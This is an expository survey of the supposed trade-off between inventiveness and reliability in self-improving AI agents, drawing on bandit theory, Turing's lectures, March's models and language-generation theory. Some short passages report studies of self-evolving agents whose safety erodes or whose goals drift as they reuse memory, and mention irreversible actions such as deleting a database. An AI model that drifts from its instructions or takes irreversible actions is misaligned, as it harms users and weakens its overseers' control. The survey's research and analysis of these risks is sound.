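# Innovation and reliability in self-improving AI agents

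## The argument, its origins and its terms

A self-improving AI agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to its own code, memory, tools or weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training) in order to perform better later. It cannot know beforehand which changes will help, so it has to try some, and most untried ideas don't work. Some people conclude that being able to produce unconventional ideas conflicts with low error and stable behaviour, so anyone who builds an inventive agent must accept an unreliable one. This argument is older than any machine on which it could be tested, and some of its key words have more than one meaning.

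### An agent that edits itself

Most current agents consist of a language model and a program around it that gives the model its instructions and carries out its actions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) calls the surrounding program the scaffold, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It defines self-improvement as a durable update to the model's weights or the scaffold that results from the agent's own operation. Under this definition, an agent that drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one has not improved itself, because it starts the next task unchanged. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) likewise counts a revision only if it changes something that the agent will use again.

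In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) also distinguishes self-improvement from self-modification and from recursive self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement recursive only if the software also gets better at improving itself. The worry about reliability applies to any agent that improves itself, recursively or not.

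*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that works on its own source code. At first it could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Its instructions were to look through the record of earlier versions, identify one improvement and implement it. SICA wrote itself an editor that changes only the relevant lines and, at the ninth iteration, a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The underlying language models stayed the same. Over fifteen iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, its success rate on fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 17% to a best of 53%. Versions 12, 13 and 14 scored 44%, 27% and 53%, though with only fifty tasks, luck may account for part of the swing.

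Liu and colleagues use the name Improver for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes of this kind. To discuss reliability, it helps to group the work slightly differently, into four steps: propose, check, adopt and act. SICA *proposes* a change when it designs and writes a new editing tool. It *checks* the change by running the new version through a set of benchmarks, with half of the score for success and a quarter each for low cost and speed. To *adopt* a change is to let it into the agent that will carry on. SICA starts each new edit from the best-scoring version in its archive of earlier versions, so a weak version like the thirteenth stays on record but the next edit builds on a better one. Finally, the changed agent *acts*, doing the work it exists for.

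Checking and adopting are separate steps because a test result still leaves a decision to make. An agent that now passes tasks it used to fail may have begun to fail tasks it used to pass. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this danger. *PACE* (2026) observes that well-known self-improving systems keep a change because of its measured score, without treating acceptance as a statistical decision. Acting is a separate step because an agent may be able to do things that nobody can undo, whereas a mistake in the first three steps wastes only time and money, provided that the tests run in a sealed-off environment. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives this irreversibility as the reason why fragility in acting agents can cause real harm as well as computational error.

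### Exploration, and three things called reliability

Exploration means trying actions, ideas or changes whose value is not yet known, and exploitation means using what already works. SICA explored when it wrote a kind of tool it had never had, and it exploited when it used its best version as the base for the next edit. The two compete for the same budget. Trying a bad idea took a long editing session and then an even more expensive run through the benchmarks. Robeyns and colleagues also found that a poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of the ideas that followed.

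"Reliability" is the more ambiguous term. It can mean that an agent makes few errors, that its behavior on the same task varies little from run to run, or that its goals and limits stay in force as it modifies itself. In this last sense, a reliable agent told never to delete a file without asking still asks after a hundred rounds of self-modification.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, show how much the first two can differ. They run an agent several times on each task and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. They measure consistency on the task as (2*p* − 1)² and average this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds nine times in ten, it scores 0.64, which is lower than if it always failed.

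Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. Larger models generally did better on safety, robustness to disturbances and calibration (how well stated confidence matches actual success), but smaller models often equalled or beat them on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs, though they did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, having more options reduces consistency while other kinds of reliability improve, and the argument would hold only for reliability in the sense of consistency. They also acknowledge that varying the route to a solution may not be a fault in open-ended creative work.

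A low error rate and consistent behaviour do not guarantee that an agent has the right goals. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues something its user does not want. Agents that change over time can also drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions as biases accumulate in memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated household became less safe early on, even though they stored experience only from harmless tasks, and that none of the models returned to its initial level of safety.

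That result fits the argument rather badly, because those agents were storing and reusing experience, which is closer to exploitation than to invention. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which an agent relies on simple rules of thumb from its memory because they correlated with past success. So limits can weaken even in an agent that isn't trying anything bold, and a builder who gave up on invention would still have the problem.

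### The premises

The argument has no single canonical statement. Pieces of it turn up in different literatures. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which approaches agents through cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, holds that self-improvement requires an agent to modify its own control laws and that unrestricted modification risks destroying skills it already had. *EvoFSM* (2026) warns that unconstrained rewriting of prompts can lead to instability and failed evolution. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity in open-ended search, the kind of search that keeps producing new things without a fixed final objective, and there is also a popular comparison with creative people, whom many suppose to be less stable than others. Assembled from such pieces, the argument runs:

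1. Large improvements need ideas that are improbable by current knowledge.
2. Most such ideas are wrong.
3. A system disposed to produce them will also err more, or change more, in what it does.
4. Therefore innovation and error-free stability pull apart.

The argument for the first premise is that familiar methods eventually stop producing gains. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising program applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. SICA's results suggest otherwise. It tripled its score with tools familiar to any working programmer, and Robeyns and colleagues list the difficulty of getting truly novel and feasible ideas out of it among its main limitations. Some of the early gain also came from the agent running faster, because the tests cut it off after five minutes. Ordinary ideas seem to improve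 an agent more when it starts out poor, so the premise is safest for an agent that has already used them up.

The argument tends to switch between two meanings of "improbable" in its second premise. If the word means unlikely to work, the premise is a truism, because ideas with a one-in-twenty chance of working will fail nineteen times in twenty. But "improbable" can also mean unlikely to occur to anyone, and some ideas of that sort are easy to recognise as right once somebody has thought of them. For these ideas, the premise is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

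Most of the dispute is about the third premise, particularly the step from "produces wrong ideas" to "acts wrongly". In the loop above, a wrong idea does no outside harm until it passes the check, becomes part of the agent and affects what the agent does. A defender of the premise can explain how this happens in two ways. The first is that the same model both invents and does the routine work, and its tendency to favor unusual ideas carries over from inventing to the routine work. The second is that the check is imperfect. If it wrongly passes one bad change in a hundred, an agent that proposes a thousand bad changes will adopt ten of them, while a more cautious agent that proposes a hundred will adopt one. Both explanations are plausible, and both depend on how the system is built.

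In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) report an experiment that bears on the disposition itself. They had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 improve a problem-solving program over 15 sessions, and placed a short statement of values in the instruction file it read at the start of each session. One version of the statement favored openness to change and included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over the safe small adjustment. An opposite version favored conservation, and a control group had no such statement. Each version ran ten times on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and matching product records. A separate program scored the results on test cases the agent had never seen.

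When results from the six tasks were pooled, the bold agents did better than the control and the conservative agents did worse. The effect sizes, +0.38 and −0.27, are the chance of outscoring the control minus the chance of scoring below it. A bold run would therefore beat a control run in about 69 of 100 pairings, counting each tie as half a win. On the game 2048, however, boldness brought no gain.

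This counts mildly against the third premise. A few lines of text set the disposition, and the bolder setting did not make the agent's product worse. But the agents had considerable safeguards. Their instructions told them to verify each change before committing it, and every session began from the last committed code. The framework also restored the values and safety rules each session, so the main experiment could hardly have shown an agent losing them. The headline scores cover only the finished programs, not the mistakes made along the way. The experiment does suggest that bold proposals need not ruin the result when they are checked before adoption.

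### Turing on infallible machines

The best-known early form of the argument is a remark by the mathematician Alan Turing in a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was then designing. He gave the lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. People usually quote the remark without its context, but the context changes its meaning.

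Near the end of the lecture, Turing imagines what is recognisably a self-improving agent, a machine whose instruction tables (programs) can modify themselves. After a while the tables might change beyond recognition but still do worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones originally wanted but by a much more efficient method. Turing compares the machine to a pupil who learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and says he would feel obliged to regard it as showing intelligence.

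He then takes up an objection from mathematical logic. For certain formal systems, no machine can sort the provable formulae from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built for that purpose must sometimes fail to answer. The objection is that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replies that the machine deserves fair play. It could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and mathematicians also blunder "when trying out new techniques". People overlook the mathematician's blunders and give him another chance, but they would probably not give the machine one. This leads to his famous conclusion that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He adds that several theorems amount to almost exactly this, but that they don't determine how much intelligence a fallible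 machine may show.

Turing's remark is a plea for tolerance, and its logical content is modest. The theorem shows that no machine can answer every question correctly, so any machine must leave some questions unanswered or get some wrong. A machine that is allowed to leave questions unanswered need never be wrong. The theorem is enough to show that zero error is too much to demand, but the third premise requires the stronger claim that error grows as invention grows, which Turing's lecture does not establish.

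The lecture stayed unpublished in Turing's lifetime, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes, but he published the idea in a different form in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably consists in a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, but "a rather slight one", which does not produce random behaviour or pointless loops. He also thought that nothing learnt can be completely certain, since it could not then be unlearnt, and he advised including a random element in a learning machine. His example is the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, which can be done by counting upwards from 51 or by picking numbers at random. Counting finds the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, while random picking would take about 150 tries on average. Turing thought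 random search was useful where there are many solutions and a systematic search may begin with a long stretch that contains none.

The same paper contains the beginnings of a reply. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to, from errors of conclusion, where a machine that is working correctly outputs something false. A wrong guess by a learning machine is at worst an error of conclusion. He also says that scientists' conjectures do no harm as long as everyone can tell them apart from proved facts. Finally, he points out that a reasoner who follows the rules of a logical system still has many permitted steps to choose from at every stage. This choice, he says, separates a brilliant reasoner from a footling one but does not affect whether the reasoning is sound.

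The modern opposing view generalises that last point. It holds that producing ideas and acting on them are separate activities that a designer can keep apart. The generator, which produces ideas, can propose wild ones if the checker, which tests them, passes only those that are sound. How often the agent acts wrongly would then depend mainly on the quality of the checker.

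## What trial and error costs a learning agent

Some ideas can be checked only by using them for real. An agent can try a new editing tool on benchmark tasks before it relies on the tool. But it can't learn whether customers prefer a new way of handling complaints without handling some complaints that way, and some customers will get the worse treatment while it learns. When an agent has to act on an idea to test it, innovation conflicts with keeping the error rate low, and statisticians have worked out how large that conflict has to be.

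### Bandits and regret

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". At each step the gambler picks one machine and sees what it pays, but never sees what the others would have paid. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, where a doctor must treat the next patient while still learning which treatment works.

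Regret is the payoff that a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best option, Δᵢ for the amount by which option *i* falls short of it, and *T*ᵢ(*n*) for the number of times the learner picks option *i* in *n* rounds. The expected regret is then

*R*ₙ = Σ Δᵢ · E[*T*ᵢ(*n*)].

If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, regret is the expected number of avoidable failures, so it measures reliability in the sense of a low error rate.

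A learner that tries to limit regret by testing every method once and then always using the one with the best record can get stuck with a bad method. Suppose one method works nine times in ten and another works one time in ten. There is a 1% chance that the good method fails its only trial while the bad one succeeds. The good method's average is then zero and the bad one's can never fall back to zero, so the learner uses the bad method forever, losing 0.8 successes per use on average. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes this failure and reviews proofs that starting with many samples of each method does not eliminate it.

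A learner that chooses its own data can wrongly give up on a good option and never correct the mistake, because it gets no more data about an option it has stopped using. This problem doesn't arise when a learner receives examples drawn at random from one fixed source. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that in that case, fitting the examples as well as possible is already close to optimal. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses "decoy" options, which look best under a false picture of the problem. Using the decoy yields exactly the payoff that the false picture predicts, so the learner never has a reason to doubt that picture.

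An agent with many good options may need little deliberate exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that when there are many options, a learner that never explores on purpose still explores somewhat, because it drops each option that disappoints and tries another. In the paper's experiments, this simple learner beat more careful ones. But an agent with only a few options, just one of them good, can't rely on finding the good one by chance.

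### The least a learner can lose

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that does well across all such problems must keep paying for exploration. For options that either succeed or fail, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the result as

lim inf (*n* → ∞) *R*ₙ / ln *n* ≥ Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior options and

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

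The quantity kl measures how fast results from an option with success rate *p* show that its rate is not *q*. Regret must eventually grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, *n*, and the learner must try each inferior option at least about ln *n* / kl times. The bound applies to learners whose use of inferior options grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*, whatever the success rates are. Without that condition, a learner that always picked the first option would violate the bound whenever that option was the best.

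The proof compares a world where the option is inferior with one where it is slightly better than everything else, so that a good learner would use it nearly all the time. A learner that has tried the option only a few times can't tell which world it is in. To do well in both, it has to keep trying the option until the chance of a mistake is roughly one in *n*. Because evidence multiplies from trial to trial, the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of *n*.

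Suppose the best method succeeds 90% of the time and an agent will face a million tasks. By this formula, which is exact only in the long run, the agent needs about 27 trials to rule out a rival method that succeeds 50% of the time, and it loses about 11 successes in the process. Ruling out a rival that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 1,130 trials and loses about 56 successes. Methods close to the best lose the agent more successes than bad ones do because they take so many more trials to distinguish from the best.

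Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods also keep regret logarithmic. They score each option by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then pick the option with the highest score. The allowance shrinks each time the learner tries that option and grows slowly while the learner tries others, so the learner never permanently abandons any option.

An agent that must learn by acting therefore cannot avoid some error. But eleven failures in a million uses is a very small loss, and the average loss per use falls towards zero as the agent goes on. Under this bound, the argument against inventive agents is stronger when there are many candidates, because the losses add up. With a thousand rivals of the 50% kind, the agent would lose about 11,000 successes.

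Consistent performance across runs is harder to achieve than low average regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret usually stays near its mean, but has a small chance of being proportional to the total number of rounds. That chance shrinks only slowly as the number of rounds grows, and learners that don't know this number in advance can do little to reduce the risk.

### When a trial pays for itself

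Whether an experiment is worth running also depends on the number of rounds. Suppose an agent has a known method that succeeds 90% of the time and thinks of a new one. There is a 20% chance that the new method succeeds 95% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 50% of the time. Suppose also that twenty trials are enough to tell which rate is the true one.

If the new method is good, the agent gains 5 successes per 100 uses. If it is bad, the agent gets 10 successes from the twenty trials instead of 18, and then goes back to the known method, having lost 8. The expected gain from trying is

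- over 1,000 uses, 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6 successes;
- over 100 uses, 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 8 = −5.4 successes.

The gains from exploring offset the losses at 640 uses. An agent that considered only its next task would never try the new method, because a first attempt has a 59% chance of success.

Even over 1,000 uses, the experiment raises expected failures from 100 to 108 in four cases out of five. The gain comes entirely from the fifth case. Someone who watched a single agent for a while would probably conclude, correctly for that agent, that exploration had made it less reliable.

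The loss also depends on how the agent runs its trials. If it requires 16 successes out of 20, it can stop at the fifth failure. A bad method reaches that point after about ten trials, so the loss is about 4 successes instead of 8, and the break-even point drops to about 320 uses. A 50% method would still pass about six times in a thousand. If the agent never looked at the method again, these rare mistakes would reduce its expected gain over 1,000 uses, otherwise 6.8 successes, by more than a quarter.

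### Slow learners in organisations

The organisation theorist James March did much to popularise the terms exploration and exploitation. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) argued that learning itself tends to displace exploration. Refining a familiar method brings faster and more certain returns than trying alternatives, and each gain in skill makes the alternatives less attractive. An organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never tries a better one for long enough to learn its value.

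March built a small simulation of how this happens. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, including "don't know", and their organisation has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. In every period, each person who disagrees with the code about a fact has a fixed probability of adopting its view. The code also moves towards the majority view of the people who are right about more facts than it is. Nobody observes reality directly, and over time everyone comes to agree with the code, whether or not it is correct.

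The organisation ended up with more knowledge when people learned slowly from the code. Fast learners improved quickly by copying a code that was more accurate than their own beliefs, but they lost the differing beliefs that could still have improved the code. Knowledge was highest by far when people learned slowly and the code was updated quickly from their beliefs. March also mixed people who adopted the code's view with probability 0.9 and people who did so with probability 0.1. For any given average speed, a mixture did better than a uniform population. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners but went to the fast learners, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

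When each fact in March's model had a 2% chance of changing per period, an organisation with fixed membership learned at first, but its code of shared beliefs then decayed until it was no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of the people each period prevented this. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few of them were right where the code was wrong. An agent that stops exploring in a changing world therefore loses the reliability it has reached.

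The model favors diversity by assuming that the code can always identify, without using any resources, which people are better informed overall than it is. If this check were poor, the slow learners' odd beliefs would do more harm.

March's second model in the same paper treats reliability as small variation in performance. Several organisations compete, and only the best performance counts. Against a single rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. Reliability then gives an organisation "a smaller chance of primacy among competitors". When an agent generates a hundred candidate changes and keeps the best, the candidates compete in the same way, so variation helps. When the agent works for a user, every result counts, so the average matters again.

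### Putting a limit on the loss

Sometimes a builder can't accept the losses of early exploration even if they would pay off later. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. They require a learner to satisfy, at every round *t*,

total expected payoff so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ *t*,

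where μ₀ is the average payoff of the existing method and α is the fraction that the learner may lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats the surplus over this floor as a budget. Before each experiment it works out a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be afterwards. If the estimate is negative, it uses the existing method and saves up.

With the 90% method from the example above and α = 0.1, each ordinary use adds 0.09 to the budget. An agent that knows nothing about the new method must allow for it failing every time, and each failure would subtract 0.81 from the budget. So the agent needs nine ordinary uses to cover one trial, and up to 180 to cover twenty. It needs fewer if early results are good.

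Wu and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is of order

√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀),

where *K* is the number of alternatives and *L* is a factor that grows very slowly with *n*. The square root appears because the worst case allows the options to be as hard to tell apart as possible. UCB without the constraint already pays the first term, and the second is the price of the guarantee. Halving the permitted loss doubles it. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of this kind, apart from the factor *L*. Since the first term grows much faster, the guarantee costs relatively little in a long run, and in their simulations with a 10% limit the constrained learner eventually did nearly as well as the free one.

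The builder has to know which existing method is safe to fall back on, but doesn't need to know its average reward. The algorithm can learn that reward along the way with only a little added regret, though later work, including *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), often assumes it is known. In practice the algorithm can explore too little. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a version for related problems often repeats the old method for a very long time before it explores at all.

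The guarantee is harder to make when actions have lasting effects. A slot machine is the same after each pull, but an agent that has deleted a database can't return to its old method and get the same reward as before. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in such settings it is impossible to guarantee that the learner's actual reward never falls behind the old method's. The constraint also applies only to total reward, and it counts every failure as at most one lost success.

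Safe exploration addresses irreversible actions. Most exploration methods assume that a learner can get from any state back to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that most physical systems would break before these methods had explored much, and proposes that a learner should visit only states from which it can return. Finding the best plan under this rule is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the paper offers a faster method that is guaranteed to be safe but may miss good plans. In a simulated exploration of Martian terrain, this method explored better than the classical ones.

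A learner needs some prior knowledge to judge whether a place is safe before going there. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) assumes a set of states known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. If a rover has a safety margin of 10 where it stands, and the margin can fall by at most 2 per metre, it may treat everything within 5 metres as safe, provided it can also get back. It then takes new measurements within that area and extends it. If the assumed limit is too low, the rover may drive off a cliff, and if it is too high, the rover hardly moves. Assuming a limit like this seems a poor fit for an agent that edits its own code, because changing one character can alter everything the program does. Restoring an earlier version is better protection for code, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

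*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows a human to rescue the learner when it gets stuck. The learner can request help, or the environment can trigger the request. This works only if someone or something detects the irreversible state and a person can repair it.

When an agent practices in simulation, its failures hurt nobody, and they can also take little computing time. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* describes SCOUT, in which small neural networks do the trial and error and a language model then learns from their successful attempts. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 0.86 on the paper's tasks, compared with 0.60 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the method saved about 60% of the computing time.

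The builder needs a simulator that resembles the real task in the ways that matter. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested the effect of a mismatch by altering a simulated household after training. Agents trained only to complete their tasks performed much worse after the change. The performance of agents also trained to explore fell less, and they recovered from 20.1% of their errors, while the others recovered from none. Rewarding only success during training can apparently teach an agent a fixed routine that is reliable only while its environment stays the same.

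### Errors that come from exploring badly

Exploration can worsen an agent's immediate results while improving later ones, but for language-model agents, weak exploration is often the immediate cause of failure. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested 13 models on a task that separates exploration errors from exploitation errors. An agent moves one cell at a time across a grid that it can only partly see. Some cells contain subtasks, some of which must come before others, and the agent has to find and complete a final one within a limited number of steps. The subtasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help.

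Park and colleagues did not compare the agents with an ideal route. They looked for steps that no sensible strategy would include. At each step they worked out which destinations would be useful:

- If the agent knows of no subtask that it could now complete, only unvisited cells are useful, and a wasted step is an exploration error.
- If the final subtask is ready, or if some subtask is ready and there is nothing left to explore, only ready subtasks are useful, and a wasted step is an exploitation error.
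- If the agent could sensibly do either, a wasted step counts as both.

A step is wasted if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination. By that test alone, an agent could wander back and forth between two targets without wasting a step, since each step takes it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also penalised an agent that, without making progress, closed a loop or used the same cell or connection more than twice. They divided each count by the number of steps that called for that kind of action.

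Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for nearly all of the variation in success rates (*R*² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounted for almost none (*R*² = 0.006). An exploration error here is a wasted step, so the result means that agents that searched badly succeeded less often, not that bolder agents did better.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the link partly reflects the design of the task. No agent can complete a subtask that it hasn't found, and an agent that finds little has few chances to make exploitation errors. Their memory experiments are more informative because they changed the agent and kept the task the same. A simple program listed the cells visited, the reachable cells not yet visited and the subtasks ready for completion, all of which were already in the agent's history. With the list, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%,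 its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its exploitation error fell from 0.160 to 0.044. A fixed trade-off between the two errors would not have allowed both to fall.

*You Know What I Mean* (2026) reports similar results on a more realistic search task, in which agents had to find the item that a user was referring to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the agent had come across the right item. Once it had, it chose correctly 87–91% of the time. A thorough search does require more tool use, though. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 used its tools less than Gemini 3 Flash did, but was slightly less accurate.

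Language models are bad at some kinds of exploration but not all. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that the models of that time were useful for suggesting promising candidates among a very large number of options, but worse than simple linear regression at picking the best option from past results. In several later experiments, models settled too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that they often fixed on the first good region they found and spent the rest of their budget there, so simple programs that explored first and exploited afterwards beat them. Training on checked answers can narrow what a model tries, which may contribute to this early settling.

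Settling early also makes an agent's choices vary between runs. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents to give a job to, and each model repeated this 30 times. UCB, the reference algorithm, usually found the better partner and mostly stayed with it. The language models settled on a partner within the first few rounds, so they used the better one almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. These runs differed because the agents had tried too little before settling, whereas Rabanser and colleagues suspected that models vary between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

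## Why covering more possibilities leads to more false output

Losses in a bandit problem come from acting on bad ideas, but producing ideas is a separate difficulty. Language models learn mostly from examples of valid text, such as sentences people wrote or programs that ran, and these examples don't show where valid text stops. A generator that stays close to the examples will seldom produce anything false, but it will miss most of the valid text it could have produced. One that moves further from them has to guess what is valid, so it risks producing false output. Since 2024, several groups of theorists have used a mathematical model simple enough for exact proofs to work out how much of this conflict is unavoidable.

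### The generation game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, for example all grammatical sentences, all true statements or all working programs. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, which means that one can number its members first, second, third and so on. (Any family of languages that computer programs can describe is countable, because one can number the programs.)

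The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true language and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce one it hasn't seen yet. Nobody tells it whether its output was valid.

A generator is consistent if, whatever the true language and the order of the examples, all its outputs are valid after some step. It may make any finite number of errors before then, and it doesn't have to detect which error is the last. An invalid output counts as a hallucination, the usual word for plausible output that is false or invalid. Breadth is how much of the true language the generator can produce, and mode collapse is the loss of breadth.

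Whole numbers can stand in for strings. The language *L*ⱼ contains the numbers 1 to *j* and all the powers of two, so *L*₅ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16, 32, …}. One last language, *L*∞, contains every positive whole number. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same family in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. Each *L*ⱼ is very sparse beyond *j*, where it contains only powers of two. Of the first million numbers, *L*₁₀₀ contains only 113, the first hundred and 13 larger powers of two.

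Suppose the generator has seen 1, 2, 4, 3, 8 and 5. The true language could be *L*₅, *L*₆, *L*₁₀₀ or *L*∞. Only the members of *L*₅ belong to every remaining candidate, so only they are certain to be valid. More generally, let *m* be the largest number shown so far that isn't a power of two. A generator that must never err on any *L*ⱼ can output only members of *L*ₘ.

If the true language is *L*∞, this caution can make the generator miss almost all of it. The adversary can show the ordinary numbers in increasing order, with powers of two in between. By the time *m* appears, all the ordinary numbers below it have appeared, so the only safe numbers left are powers of two. The generator will produce at most 20 of the first million numbers, and that share falls towards zero as the range grows.

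### Valid output from a shrinking range

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a consistent generator exists for every countable list of languages. This was surprising because of an older problem, naming the true language, which no method can solve for most infinite lists. Mark Gold posed that problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later analysed it. A generator can therefore produce valid strings forever without being able to identify the language they come from.

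In the number example, consistency is easy because a generator can produce only powers of two, which belong to every language on the list. Most lists have no such common core. A generator fails on them if it follows the obvious strategy of using the first language on the list that fits the examples and moving on when an example contradicts it. If *L*∞ is first on the list and the true language is *L*₅, no example ever contradicts *L*∞, because every member of *L*₅ is also in *L*∞. The generator therefore produces 6, 7, 9 and other invalid numbers forever.

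Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language is therefore a subset of the critical one before it. The true language becomes critical after finitely many steps and remains so, because any earlier language that doesn't contain it lacks one of its strings, and the adversary must eventually show that string. From then on, every critical language further down the list is a subset of the true one. At step *t* the generator looks at the first *t* languages and produces a string from the last critical one.

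With the list *L*∞, *L*₁, *L*₂, …, the critical languages are *L*∞, which comes first, and *L*ₘ. The generator uses *L*ₘ once it reaches that point in the list, so it eventually follows the cautious policy above. If an adversary alternates between the next power of two and the next ordinary number, the generator soon outputs only powers of two.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledged this weakness. Their generator at first produces too wide a range of strings, including invalid ones, and later keeps narrowing that range to avoid errors. They compared the first phase to hallucination and the second to mode collapse, and left open whether every consistent generator must have the same weakness.

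### Why full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied the strictest kind of breadth, mainly when the examples are random draws from a fixed probability distribution over the true language. This kind of breadth requires that, as the number of examples grows, the strings the generator could produce come to match the unseen part of the true language exactly, with nothing false and nothing missing. They proved that, for any collection whose languages a learner can't identify from examples, no generator in a very broad class can meet this requirement. Most infinite collections of interest are of this kind.

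Angluin had already worked out which collections those are. A collection is identifiable only if each of its languages has a finite "tell-tale" set of strings that no smaller language in the collection fully contains. *L*∞ has no such set. If *m* is the largest number in any finite set, then *L*ₘ contains the whole set and is smaller than *L*∞, so no finite amount of evidence can rule out all the smaller languages.

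The difficulty disappears if *L*∞ is not on the list, because the largest ordinary number in each remaining language is its tell-tale. It also disappears if the list contains only *L*∞ and the first thousand others, because the number 1,001 then distinguishes *L*∞ from the rest. The full list is hard because infinitely many smaller candidates approximate *L*∞ more and more closely.

The proof applies to generators for which some procedure can decide whether a given string is a possible output. Language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time meet this condition, because one can multiply the model's probabilities for the successive tokens and check whether the result is above zero. If such a generator had no errors and full breadth, a learner could test whether any string is valid by checking whether it had already appeared or the generator could produce it. The learner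 could then use this test to identify the true language, which is impossible for these collections.

In the number game, a direct argument works without that condition. The adversary shows *L*₃ until the generator's range is exactly the unseen part of *L*₃. This must happen eventually, because *L*₃ may be the true language. The adversary then shows 5 and continues with *L*₅ until the range matches the unseen part of *L*₅. Continuing this way forever, it shows every number, so the true language was *L*∞, and the generator's range was far too small infinitely often.

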